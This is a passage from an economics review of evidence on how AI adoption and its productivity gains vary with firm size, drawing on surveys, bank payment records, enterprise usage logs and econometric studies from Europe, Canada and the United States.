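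Large firms may find it easier to turn saved time into smaller payrolls. A cut of 0.7 percent is 35 jobs at the 5,000-person accounting firm and a twelfth of a job at the 12-person firm. If AI saves each of the 12 people a few minutes a day, the firm keeps all of them, and its measured productivity rises only if they use the time to bring in more work. When Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about output per worker, small and large firms expected AI to raise it by nearly the same amount, 2.97 percent at small firms and 3.06 percent at large ones.

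All these figures are executives' expectations, which vary a lot between surveys. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, less than even the small American firms expected for 2026 alone. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity at their firm in the previous three years.

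### What European firms say is stopping them

Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in the European Central Bank paper *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, analyzed answers from about 5,000 firms in 12 countries in December 2025. About 70 percent of firms used AI at least occasionally. This is much higher than the American Census rate, partly because the central bank gives more weight to firms of greater economic importance and counts pilot projects as use.

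| | Under 10 workers | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use AI | 41% | 35% | 25% | 13% |
| Use it infrequently or moderately | 50% | 56% | 66% | 79% |
| Main reason for not using it more: AI is not useful to the firm | 23% | 21% | 12% | 8% |
| Main reason for not using it more: incompatible systems | 16% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The share of firms reporting "significant" use is about 7 or 8 percent in every size class. This fits poorly with the fixed-cost theory, which predicts that large firms should be furthest ahead where AI needs the most integration. Among firms that use AI, significant use is slightly more common in the smallest class, at roughly one in eight against one in twelve. But firms judged for themselves what counted as significant. An owner who drafts every quotation with a chatbot may call that significant, while a bank with 50 AI projects may call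 its use moderate. Selection may also matter, since fewer of the very small firms adopt AI.

A shortage of skills is the most common barrier overall, and small and large firms cite it about equally often. Ferrando and colleagues found that 24 percent of firms with fewer than 250 workers cited it, compared with 26 percent of larger ones. Large firms more often cited concerns about data, privacy and ethics (23 percent, compared with 16 percent of smaller firms) and incompatible systems (23 percent, compared with 17 percent). These answers support the small-firm theory, in which old systems and slow approvals hold large firms back.

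However, large and small firms were partly answering different questions. The central bank asked every firm without significant AI use about barriers, including firms that already used AI a little. About 45 percent of the very small firms in that group did not use AI at all, compared with about 14 percent of the large ones. Most of the large firms were therefore explaining why they did not use AI more, and firms usually discover that their systems are incompatible only after trying to connect them.

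Firm age gives a rough check on how much old systems matter. Twelve percent of firms up to five years old cited incompatibility, compared with 25 percent of those between five and ten and 19 percent of those over ten, so the problem does not grow steadily with age. The youngest firms made up only 3 percent of the sample, so their figure is uncertain.

Only 9 percent of firms across the euro area said that AI would cost more than it was worth. Financing may still matter, since a small firm may have to wait years for a project to pay off. Among firms with fewer than 250 workers, those using their own funds or subsidized bank loans were each about 8 percentage points more likely to use AI, and those using ordinary bank loans were 4.6 points more likely. Among larger firms, only the use of their own funds was clearly linked to AI use. Firms that can raise money may also be better run, so these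 links don't show that a loan would lead a firm to adopt AI.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025, using Eurostat's annual survey of 157,000 enterprises with at least 10 workers. Adoption was lowest where many firms reported that AI was a poor fit because they lacked data or expertise, had incompatible technology, or believed AI was not useful. Over the period, low adoption became more closely linked to poor fit and less closely linked to cost and to legal and privacy worries. Industries with more computing skills and better organization also adopted more AI.

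These results fit the idea that AI needs complementary assets. But the measure groups firms that lack usable data with firms that see no use for AI, and the two cases lead to opposite conclusions about why small firms don't use it. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because firms may notice a skills shortage only once they start using AI.

The central bank's survey offered six reasons, none of which was a lack of people to check AI output. The closest was distrust of AI's results, which 15 percent of the smallest firms cited and 13 percent of those with 10 to 249 workers. A firm might distrust the results because it has nobody to check them or because it checked them and found them poor. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about verification, even though verification is a large part of the theory.

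### Does AI have less to offer small firms?

Small firms may go without AI because they have little use for it. A three-person roofing company, for example, has few documents to draft and no customer database worth analyzing, so helping it integrate AI and check its output would achieve little.

The most direct support comes from small firms themselves. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* reports a late 2024 survey of over 5,000 small and medium-sized enterprises, including one-person businesses, in seven countries. Thirty-one percent used generative AI, and 57 percent of the rest said it did not suit their work. In the euro area, the smallest firms were almost three times as likely as large ones to say AI was not useful.

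Non-users in the OECD survey had other worries as well: 54 percent cited legal or copyright concerns, 52 percent worried about what happens to the information they enter, and 50 percent said their employees lacked the skills. Together with unsuitability, these add up to 213 percent, so non-users gave more than two of the four reasons on average. At least 11 percent must have cited both unsuitability and legal concerns, and solving the legal problem might not be enough for those firms.

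Among non-users, 42 percent said AI could help them with skill gaps. This is consistent with the 57 percent who found AI unsuitable, because the two groups could be almost entirely different firms. The 42 percent would be the most likely to benefit from outside help.

It is fairer to compare firms within industries where AI clearly suits the work. Allen reports that about 33 percent of American professional services firms and 30 percent of financial firms used AI at the end of 2025. Most firms in any industry are small, so these are mainly small firms' rates. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in the same two industries and in the information industry. Small firms therefore lag even where AI has a lot to offer, although firms in the same industry can do very different work, as a local insurance agent and a national insurer do in finance.

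Firms may also answer "not useful" because of fixed costs. The owner of the 20-person firm in the earlier invented example would correctly conclude that AI is not worth having, but should change that answer once a vendor offers to take over integration and checking. In a survey that records only the first answer, this owner looks the same as the roofer.

In the OECD survey, 65 percent of small firms using generative AI said it had improved employees' performance, but only 26 percent said it had raised revenue and 29 percent said it helped them compete with larger companies. A third or fewer had trained staff, set internal guidelines or looked into the legal issues. These steps might increase their gains, or they might cost more than they bring in. Small firms may also report few compliance problems because they have not looked for any.

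An experiment inside the European Central Bank's survey gives some evidence that firms misjudge what AI could do for them. Ferrando and colleagues report that about 80 percent of firms underestimated the share of similar firms that had invested in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figure, and those firms planned to put nearly 2 percentage points more of their investment into AI. If every firm that held back had already worked out that AI was useless to it, the figure should not have changed their plans. The firms may have learned that AI was more useful than they thought, or they may just have feared missing out.

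## Usage logs and payment records

*Small Business Pulse* (2026), from the American bank Chase, reports that 83 percent of about 700 small business owners surveyed in July 2026 said they used AI in their business. In the same month, about 16 percent of Chase's small business customers bought an AI tool with a Chase business credit card. Both figures can be right, because owners who use a free chatbot, an AI feature inside existing software or a tool bought on a personal card would report using AI in the survey, but their business card records would not show an AI purchase.

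Payment records and usage logs (a supplier's records of who used its product and how much) show how much the same firm spends on AI or uses it from month to month, so researchers can see whether it kept using AI after trying it.

However, the results depend heavily on whose customers the records cover. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the US businesses in the records of Ramp, which issues business cards, paid for AI in September 2026. The FRED Blog took its figure of more than half from the same records. Ramp's rate is about three and a half times Chase's from two months earlier. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software, and Chase's rate counts only AI bought with its credit cards, so neither rate describes US businesses as a whole.

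### ChatGPT Enterprise at public companies

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that employers buy and administer centrally. They matched customer accounts to American public companies, partly with a language model, and linked each company's weekly usage to its published financial statements. To avoid revealing commercial details, they used only a random sample of the matched customers. The final sample had 417 customers with usage data and a comparison group of 11,784 companies with no matching account.

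| Median in 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Other public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Workers | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | $113 million | $10 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |

Median R&D and median revenue are both roughly 11 times as high for customers as for other companies, so much of the raw R&D gap may reflect company size rather than unusual inventiveness.

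A better test of complementary assets uses what companies had built up per worker by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Chatterji and colleagues added up each company's past spending on R&D and, separately, on selling, general and administrative costs, writing off part of each total every year. They used the administrative total as a rough measure of organizational know-how. Among companies with similar numbers of workers, those with more of either per worker were more likely to become customers. Doubling the administrative total per worker raised the chance of adoption by about 1.4 percentage points, as much as doubling the workforce. The true effects are probably larger, because the sampling removed some customers from the data.

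ChatGPT cannot have caused spending that came before it, so this result supports the idea that AI needs complementary assets. But administrative spending also pays for head offices, and companies with large head offices have more of the desk work that chatbots do well. When Chatterji and colleagues excluded technology and other research-heavy industries, the estimate for administrative spending halved and was no longer statistically significant. The link with R&D remained, though it was already much weaker.

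Among customers, larger companies used ChatGPT less per worker. The estimates imply that a company with twice as many workers generated about 37 percent less text per worker, and only about 26 percent more in total. The difference arose because a smaller share of workers were active at larger companies, though the average active user sent about as many messages as at a smaller one. A large company may have bought accounts for only some departments, or may employ many people who rarely sit at a computer. Companies with more buildings and equipment per worker also sent fewer messages per worker.

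Revenue per worker did not clearly predict how heavily a customer would use the product. Customers with above-median use tended to have higher revenue and market value per worker, even after adjusting for industry and size, but this comparison cannot show whether the use or the success came first.

These results count against the idea that large firms lead in depth of use as well as in adoption. The European Central Bank similarly found that "significant" use of AI was about equally common in every size class.

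Adoption dates are also of little use for measuring how heavily firms use AI. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among those that had adopted it by June 2025. The logs don't record who checks this output. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at their firm, while managers and executives sent fewer, so some of the heaviest users may be those least able to spot mistakes.

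OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise to large organizations, so the finding that its buyers are large partly reflects the product's intended market. Smaller companies are more likely to buy ChatGPT Business, and Chatterji and colleagues removed known customers of that plan from the comparison group. This sensibly avoids treating OpenAI customers as non-users, but a small company paying for ChatGPT may then be counted as neither an adopter nor a non-adopter. Counting these companies as adopters would probably have made the typical adopter smaller. Chatterji and colleagues note a possible error in the other direction, since companies that use another provider's AI count as non-adopters. If those companies also tend to be large, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

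The study also does not cover small firms in the ordinary sense, since its typical non-customer has 424 workers, which makes it a large firm in European statistics. OpenAI employs three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors. The result rests on OpenAI's private customer records, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

### What small businesses pay

Bank records include much smaller firms. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) covers 4.6 million firms with Chase business accounts between 2019 and 2025 and identifies payments for more than 500 AI tools. By December 2025, 17.7 percent of the firms had paid for AI at least once.

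That is almost exactly the Census Bureau's rate for the same period, but the match is partly a coincidence. The bank's figure includes firms that paid once and stopped, as well as people who work alone, whom the Census survey leaves out. The Census figure includes firms that use only free tools.

Most of these firms spend little. The median user paid about $30 a month in 2025, down from about $80 in 2022, as newcomers bought cheap subscriptions. About 63 percent paid $40 a month or less, and 16 percent paid more than $150. Median monthly spending rose from about $50 to $90 by 2025 among firms that first paid in 2019, and from $20 to $29 among those that started in 2024.

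A firm paying $30 a month spends $360 a year, about what the small firms in the survey of American finance chiefs planned to spend per worker. Spending this low fits the idea that very small firms mostly buy subscriptions and do no integration work.

A few firms spend far more on AI than the rest. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1 percent of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026, and the top 10 percent about $650. The top figure was more than 600 times what the typical company spent, so the typical company spent about $12 per employee or less. Heavy spenders need not be large, since a ten-person software company with a monthly bill of $74,000 would reach $7,400 per employee.

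### Firm age and employees

JPMorganChase also measured how long it took for 10 percent of the firms founded in each year to start paying for AI. The bank emphasizes that firms founded in 2025 reached that share almost 13 times as fast as those founded in 2019. The last column below adds 12 months for each founding year after 2019 to put all the groups on one calendar.

| Year founded | Months until 10% had paid for AI | Months counted from the 2019 group's start |
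|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77 | 77 |
| 2020 | 62 | 74 |
| 2021 | 51 | 75 |
| 2022 | 37 | 73 |
| 2023 | 23 | 71 |
| 2024 | 15 | 75 |
| 2025 | 6 | 78 |

Every group reached 10 percent within about seven months of the others. Cheap AI subscriptions became available to all firms at once, and most of the time counted as waiting for the older firms fell in years when there was little to buy. The speed difference is therefore weak evidence that older firms are slow to adopt.

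Comparing firms in the same month avoids this problem, and the gap between younger and older firms is then modest. In July 2026, Chase found that 17 percent of businesses between five and ten years old paid for AI by card, compared with 13 percent of those at least 20 years old. Some of that difference may come from the owners' ages. In the second report of its series, JPMorganChase found the highest adoption rates among Millennial and Generation Z owners, who probably run younger firms on average.

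Whether a firm has employees matters more than its revenue. By December 2025, 26.1 percent of firms with employees had paid for AI, compared with 15.3 percent of those without. Revenue does not explain the gap. Among firms taking in less than $250,000 a year, the rates were 27.6 percent with employees and 14.3 percent without. Among firms without employees that took in more than $250,000, the rate was 19 percent. Firms with employees that took in more than $250,000 were about two points behind those that took in less.

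JPMorganChase suggests that having staff to put AI to use may matter more than having money. Staff time would then be a complementary asset that a person working alone has little of. But a firm with several workers also has more people who might ask for a subscription. A firm with employees but less than $250,000 in revenue may also be a start-up funded by investors, and start-ups may be keen on AI for other reasons.

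### Revenue after a year of paying

The third report in the series, the JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026), covers about 124,000 small businesses that tried AI, and compares those that began paying for it consistently with those that did not become regular users. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, gives the main results. Regular payers took in about $47,000 more in their first year than the other firms, or about 4 percent of the $1.2 million that the average firm had taken in the year before. Their expenses rose by about $31,000, and their profit margins barely changed.

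Using firms that tried AI as the comparison group removes one kind of selection, since every firm in the study was curious enough about AI to pay for it at least once. But whether a firm keeps paying may depend on how its business is doing. A growing firm can easily afford another subscription and has more work to use it on, while a struggling firm cancels whatever it can.

To see how much this could matter, suppose 200 firms try an AI tool that has no effect on revenue. Half happen to be growing by 8 percent a year, and the other half are not growing. Three-quarters of the growing firms keep paying, but only a quarter of the others do.

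| | Growing by 8% | Not growing | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paying | 75 firms | 25 firms | 6% |
| Stop paying | 25 firms | 75 firms | 2% |

The firms that pay regularly grow 4 percentage points faster than those that only tried the tool, even though the tool is useless. Checking that both groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand would weaken this objection, but it would not detect an owner who subscribed because a big order was about to arrive. Some firms may also stop paying because AI did not suit their work. The comparison could then be right about the firms that continued but would overstate what a typical small firm should expect.

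The results also differed by firm age. Firms at least eight years old showed no statistically significant revenue gain at any point in 18 months. In months 13 to 18, regular payers between four and seven years old were 7.3 percent ahead of the comparison group, and those up to three years old were 6.1 percent ahead. Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, told Lichtenberg that older firms may have established processes that make AI harder to integrate or lack the staff to integrate it, but that the data can't be used to test either explanation.

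Selection could produce the same pattern. Some young firms are taking off while others are failing, and those taking off may be more likely to keep paying for AI. Older firms' revenue tends to be steadier whether or not they pay for it. Older firms showed no significant gain, but a small one could be lost in the ordinary variation between firms. If old processes were the whole explanation, the youngest firms might be expected to gain the most, and by these estimates they did not.

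The study is still evidence against the claim that small firms need a large firm's assets to gain from AI. That claim could be true only if selection explained the whole 4 percent, and no one has shown that it does. The study doesn't test whether large firms gain more, because its sample contains no large firms. Its result is also consistent with the fixed-cost theory, which doesn't predict that a $30 subscription needing little integration will fail at a small firm.

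In 2024, a large e-commerce platform in China added AI tools to the software that its sellers already used to run their shops. The tools drew on the platform's own models and data, so small firms did not have to build the system themselves. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, linked complete records of each seller's AI use to its monthly sales, focusing on sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). They compared the change in sales at firms that adopted the tools with the change at similar firms that had not adopted them, and found that AI raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent. Most of this came from a 47 percent increase in orders.

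Percentage gains were largest for the smallest sellers and for those whose costs had been highest relative to sales. The fixed-cost theory predicts this pattern when a vendor supplies the complementary assets. But sellers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they were preparing to expand. Barwick and colleagues checked for this with instrumental variables, which use only the part of adoption driven by an outside influence, and the results held up. Online shops may be an unusually easy case, though, because the platform already holds the product listings and sales records that other firms would have to connect.

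### Who keeps the extra revenue

The owners in the American study could have earned more even though margins stayed flat, because profit grows with revenue when the margin is constant. A firm with a 10 percent margin and $1.2 million in revenue makes $120,000, and 4 percent revenue growth would raise that to $124,800. *Scaling up* implies a larger increase of about $16,000, based on $47,000 in added revenue and $31,000 in added expenses, but both of those estimates are uncertain. Neither accounts for the owner's unpaid hours, which bank records do not show.

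On these figures, about two-thirds of the extra revenue went to added expenses. Very little of that can have gone to AI providers if regular payers spent close to the median of $360 a year, which is about 1 percent of the added expenses. Lichtenberg reports that software and digital marketing took up a larger share of these firms' card spending. The rest may have gone to the ordinary costs of a bigger business, such as inventory and wages.

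Evidence from Ramp's customers also suggests growth more than savings. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) linked spending records to workforce data for more than 21,000 US firms and found that adopters increased employment by 10 percent. This result has the same selection problem, because firms that plan to expand may be more likely to buy AI. But if small firms do use AI to grow and hire in step with revenue, their revenue per worker will hardly change, and a study that uses this measure would find little benefit even if the owners were earning more.

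Teece's argument about complementary assets suggests that the owners of advertising space might also profit from AI. A small shop can use AI to write more advertisements, but it still has to buy space for them. If its competitors have the same AI subscription and bid for the same space, the price may rise until the owner of the space collects much of the gain. A large firm with a well-known brand and its own marketing staff depends less on buying advertising space, so it might keep more of any extra revenue from AI.

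## Statistical studies of productivity by firm size

Testing whether firms gain more from AI because they are large requires data on firms of many sizes, including whether each firm uses AI and how much it produces per worker. JPMorganChase's revenue study and the ChatGPT Enterprise logs can't answer this question, but economists have assembled data of this kind for the European Union, Canada, Ireland, France and American manufacturing. The EU study makes the most direct comparison by size, and it found larger gains at larger firms.

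### Twelve thousand European firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raises labor productivity at European firms by 4 percent on average, with significantly larger gains at medium-sized and large firms than at small ones. The researchers, who work at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, matched the investment bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 European and 800 American firms outside finance to the firms' accounts. Large firms were also more likely to adopt AI; 45 percent of those with more than 250 workers used it, compared with 24 percent of those with 10 to 49.

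Small firms here have fewer than 50 workers, so a firm of 100 is in the group that gains more from AI. In the Census figures, too, adoption starts to rise with size only above 50 workers. Firms may therefore start to gain more from AI at a much smaller size than the phrase "large organizations" suggests.

The result does not rule out gains for small firms. Three of the same researchers, Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, write in a later policy brief, *Europe's position in the global AI landscape*, that larger firms capture most of the benefits at present but that smaller ones also stand to gain.

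Fixed costs alone would not obviously produce this gap, because labor productivity measures output and leaves out much of what firms spend on integration and checking. In the earlier invented example, AI was worth $1,000 per worker at every firm, and size mattered only because of that spending. If small firms' output per worker rises less, they must be getting less out of the AI itself. Perhaps they save money by skipping the integration, or checking takes up a bigger share of their working hours.

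### How American firms stand in for an experiment

Simply comparing adopters with non-adopters would be distorted by selection, so Aldasoro and colleagues used an instrument, which is something that makes a firm more or less likely to adopt AI but has no other connection to its productivity. A lottery for free AI subscriptions would be ideal. Without one, they used the behavior of similar firms in the United States.

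The study matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that were similar in innovation, investment, management practices and use of outside finance. It then gave the European firm a score equal to the share of those American firms that used AI, and compared European firms with high scores to those with low scores.

Suppose there are two groups of European firms (the numbers here are invented). Half of the first group's American counterparts use AI, and a tenth of the second group's do. Among the European firms themselves, 45 percent use AI in the first group and 20 percent in the second. Output per worker is 1 percent higher in the first group. If AI is the only reason, the 25 extra adopters in every 100 firms raised the average by 1 percent, so each must have gained about 4 percent (1 divided by 0.25).

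This removes some kinds of selection. A European firm may adopt AI because it has just won a big contract, but the contract has no effect on what American firms do. The researchers argue, in a column quoted in a reader comment on Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, that American firms' adoption should be independent of conditions specific to Europe because they operate under different institutions, regulations and policies.

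That argument addresses causes specific to Europe, such as a subsidy that raises both AI use and productivity, but not causes that operate on both sides of the Atlantic. The study adjusts for sector, which accounts for a worldwide boom that lifts a whole industry, but not for one that favors the industry's most innovative firms.

A deeper problem with the matching is that the traits it uses can affect productivity without any AI. Two European firms in the same sector receive different American adoption rates only because they differ in size, innovation, investment, management or finance. A well-managed European firm, for example, is matched to well-managed American firms, which tend to use AI, but its good management also makes it more productive directly. The researchers report tests showing that the matched American and European firms look almost identical, but these tests don't address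 differences between European firms. Adjusting directly for every trait used in the matching would address them better, but would leave the instrument with little variation of its own.

The American sample is also small. Splitting 800 firms into ten sectors and three size classes would leave about 27 in each group. An adoption rate of 30 percent estimated from 27 firms has a margin of error of about 17 points, even before firms are matched on management or innovation. Errors like this mainly make the results less precise, and they matter most when a study splits its sample, as it must to compare small firms with large ones.

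The size gap would be false only if the instrument failed more badly for large firms than for small ones. That could happen because large European firms are more likely to sell in the same world markets as their American counterparts, so good years in those markets would lift both. But nobody has shown that it did, and the study remains the best direct evidence that gains from AI rise with firm size.

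The survey also combines "big data analytics and AI" in one question, so a supermarket chain that has analyzed its loyalty-card records for a decade counts as an adopter even if it has never used generative AI. The 4 percent therefore covers both old and new technology, and the effect of generative AI alone could be larger or smaller.

### Capital, software and training

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more capital, such as equipment and software. They found no loss of jobs in the short run, and wages were higher at firms that used AI. The American finance chiefs, by contrast, expected large firms to pull ahead mainly by cutting staff.

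A 4 percent rise in output per worker does not mean a 4 percent rise in profit, because the firm has to pay for any capital it added. If capital accounts for a third of output, as is commonly assumed, a firm needs about 12 percent more capital per worker to get that rise from capital alone. Small firms may find this harder to finance, so access to money could explain some of the size gap even if small firms were just as good at checking and integrating AI.

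*AI adoption, productivity and employment* measures some complementary assets and reports that investment in software and data, and in workforce training, helps firms get the full benefit of AI. According to Slashdot, an extra percentage point of spending on training "amplified" AI's productivity effect by 5.9 percent, and an extra point on software and data added 2.4 percent. It is unclear whether these figures are percentages of the 4 percent effect or percentage points. In the first case, the extra training raises the gain to only 4.24 percent. In the second, it raises the gain to 9.9 percent, so the training would add more than the AI itself.

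The American adoption rates stand in for random variation in which firms adopt AI, but not in which firms train their staff. Firms that train more may also have better managers or more capable recruits, so the link with training, whatever its size, does not establish that training is the cause.

Earlier research points the other way. In *Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training*, Brunello, Rückert and colleagues (2023) used firm data from the EU, Britain and the United States and found that employers tend to cut training per employee after adopting advanced digital technologies. They estimate that training and these technologies are substitutes, so having more of one makes the other less valuable. The two papers can both be right if other digital technologies replace skills, and so reduce the need to teach them, while using AI takes more skill, for instance because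 somebody has to judge its output.

Even strong evidence that training increases the gains from AI would not be enough to explain why large firms gain more, because large firms would also have to do more training. The clearest test would be to compare small and large firms that spend the same share of their budgets on training and software, and see how much of the difference in gains remains.

### What remains after counting other capabilities

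Canadian researchers measured a wider range of complementary assets. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarizes a study by Jiang Li and Huju Liu, who linked 2019 and 2021 surveys of technology use to government business records. Firms that used data analytics were 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms that did not. The difference was 8.1 points for advanced robotics, 3 for staff training in information technology, 2.8 for cloud computing and 2 for research and development.

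Li and Liu then compared the labor productivity of AI adopters and non-adopters, adjusting for more differences at each step.

| Differences taken into account | Adopters' productivity lead |
|---|---|
| Industry, size, age, capital per worker, ownership and trade | 16.8% |
| The same, plus productivity before adopting AI | 10.2% |
| The same, plus the five capabilities above | 5.1% (not statistically significant) |

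Adopters' productivity lead shrinks by more than a third after adjusting for their higher productivity before adoption, and half of the remaining lead disappears after also adjusting for their other technology, research and training. Adopters' productivity also did not grow significantly faster in the short term.

Statistics Canada concludes that complementary investments are critical to gaining AI's benefits. Its results are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it, because they would look much the same if analytics and robotics made firms productive and AI added nothing. The regression also estimates a single AI effect for all firms, regardless of their other capabilities. The estimate would be 5 percent if AI raised every firm's productivity by 5 percent, or if firms with the right capabilities gained 10 percent and the others gained nothing, with both groups weighted equally.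 To tell these cases apart, researchers need to estimate AI's effect separately for firms with and without each capability.

The adjustment may also remove some of AI's own effect. If a firm moves its records to the cloud to use AI, its productivity is higher partly because of AI, but the last row of the table counts that part as an effect of cloud computing.

Because Li and Liu hold firm size constant, their result doesn't show whether large adopters gained more than small ones. AI adoption in Canada tends to rise with firm size. If large firms also have more analytics and robots, Li and Liu's result suggests that a study that ignored these could attribute to AI gains that came from older technology.

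The surveys predate ChatGPT. About 12 percent of Canadian firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2025, twice the share of a year earlier, so few of today's adopters can have been using it in 2021.

### Ireland: gains that came late and faded

Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, used official Irish records from 2013 to 2024, which include two years in which firms could buy generative AI. They paired adopters with firms that had seemed about equally likely to adopt and compared how productivity changed in each group. If an adopter's productivity rises by 6 percent and a similar non-adopter's by 5 percent, the estimated effect of AI is 1 percentage point. Repeating the comparison at different intervals after adoption shows when a gain arrives and how long it lasts.

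On average, the gains were small, arrived late and did not last. This only partly fits the J-curve. A delay makes sense if firms have to reorganize first, but the know-how they build up should then continue to produce gains. Competition could explain why the gains faded, since competitors can buy the same tools.

However, only early adopters have used AI long enough to appear in the longest comparisons. A firm that started in 2023 has only about a year of later data, so the evidence that gains fade must come mostly from firms that adopted AI before generative AI existed.

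Siedschlag and Duran found immediate gains that were much larger and more lasting than average at firms that used AI for marketing, business administration or computer security. They found the same at firms with tools that automate workflows or support decisions, such as robotic process automation, software that carries out routine clerical steps like copying figures from an invoice into a ledger.

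Small firms can use AI for these tasks too, since almost every business has invoices and needs customers, and vendors sell packaged tools for both. If the Irish pattern holds elsewhere, a small firm that picks the right task may do better than a large firm that adopts AI without a clear purpose. However, firms choose their own uses, and those that automate invoices may already have kept good records. A study that compares many uses is also more likely to find one that looks good by chance.

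### Buying AI and building it

Small firms mostly buy AI, and French evidence suggests that buyers gained less than firms that built their own. Calvino and Fontanelli, in *AI Users Are Not All Alike*, used a French survey in which firms reported whether they bought their AI from an outside provider or developed it themselves. Both groups tended to be more productive than firms that didn't use AI. For buyers, this lead could be explained by the fact that firms that were already productive and heavily digital were more likely to buy AI. Developing AI was still linked to higher productivity after the researchers accounted for such existing differences.

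French firms that bought AI were larger than other firms, but when Calvino and Fontanelli compared firms with similar information and communications technology, size no longer helped to predict which ones bought AI. This roughly fits the theory of complementary assets, in which large firms buy AI more often because of their other resources, and a small firm with the same resources should be about as likely to buy it. Firms that developed AI were still larger and younger after this adjustment, so something else about size matters for building AI.

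This evidence is about adoption, and the pattern may not hold for gains. The result for firms that develop AI also doesn't show that a firm should build its own system. These firms have unusual staff, who may raise productivity in ways the survey doesn't record. Some may also sell the AI they build, so their productivity would partly reflect a successful product.

The distinction between building and buying AI has become less clear since the research first circulated in 2023. At the time, a bought system was often a tool for one purpose. Now a subscription gives a small firm access to a model that almost no company could build, and the firm can add its own records and instructions. Castellacci argues that the distinction applies to each application rather than to the firm, because the same firm may subscribe to a chatbot, build a forecasting model and assemble a third tool from free components.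 An estimate for the whole firm averages over these applications. KPMG's assistant would count simply as bought, even though it draws on the company's own archive.

Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found only four that recorded what the AI was used for. This may help explain why estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary so much. A small firm that uses AI for one task and a large firm that uses it for fifty both count as adopters, and the data don't include the number of tasks or their purpose.

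More recent French figures suggest that buying a general-purpose tool still does little for productivity by itself. Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of firms with at least 20 workers were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mostly general tools for support work such as sales and administration. Productivity gains have been limited so far. Knowledge-intensive industries have also built AI into production and innovation, and comparing their gains with those of other industries would be a good test of whether this integration raises productivity.

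### Old factories and large ones

American manufacturing provides the best evidence for separating size from age. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* uses two surveys, for 2017 and 2021, that the researchers designed with the Census Bureau, along with performance data for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses up to 2022. It measures total factor productivity, or output relative to all of a plant's inputs, not just its workers. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on its index of AI use were 1.33 percent less productive, after adjusting for many other characteristics.

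This result can be consistent with the European one because the European study measures output per worker, while the American study also adjusts for capital. Suppose a factory buys robots and ends up with 18 percent more capital per worker. If capital accounts for a third of output, output per worker should rise by about 6 percent. If it rises by only 4 percent, the European measure shows a gain of 4 percent and the American measure shows a loss of about 2 percent. AI-using plants did invest more in robots and cut staff. They also had more half-finished goods waiting on the factory floor, a sign that production was not running smoothly.

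The researchers also used an instrument, based on whether a shortage of AI expertise had impeded adoption at a plant, and the estimated loss grew to about 44 percent. That figure applies to plants that were close to the line between adopting AI and not, rather than to the average adopter, because an instrument can measure AI's effect only at businesses whose decision it changes. A digitally advanced plant that would have adopted AI regardless doesn't affect the estimate. Instruments also magnify errors. In the invented European example, the last step was to divide by 0.25, so any error in the productivity difference would have become four times as large.

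The losses fell mainly on older plants, partly because they abandoned management practices that had worked well. Under lean manufacturing, a factory makes goods as orders arrive, keeps little stock and lets workers deal with problems as they come up. Many uses of AI rely instead on forecasting, which suits factories that produce in advance and sell from stock. The December 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* attributes about half of the loss at older plants to abandoned practices, up from about a third in the April 2025 version.

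These factories had good routines and lost them, so AI may disrupt a valuable asset that an old firm already has. The theory is mostly about assets that a firm lacks.

Later results were better. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, early adopters that survived also tended to grow faster, but growth among survivors can hide losses from closures. For example, if ten equal-sized plants adopt AI, two close and the other eight grow by 3 percent, a study of the survivors would report 3 percent growth even though the group's total output had fallen by almost 18 percent.

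The study adjusts for size throughout, so size alone doesn't explain why old plants did worse than young ones. Among small businesses, the JPMorganChase Institute similarly found a clear rise in revenue only at firms less than eight years old. Age therefore seems to matter separately from size, and it can hide part of an advantage that comes from being large.

For example, suppose AI raises productivity by 2 percent at small young firms, and that this gain is 3 points higher if a firm is large and 2 points lower if it is old. If 80 percent of large firms are old but only 40 percent of small ones are, large firms gain 3.4 percent on average and small ones 1.2 percent. A study that ignored age would therefore estimate the advantage of size at 2.2 points instead of 3. It would also fail to identify the firms likely to gain the most, which in this example are large and young.

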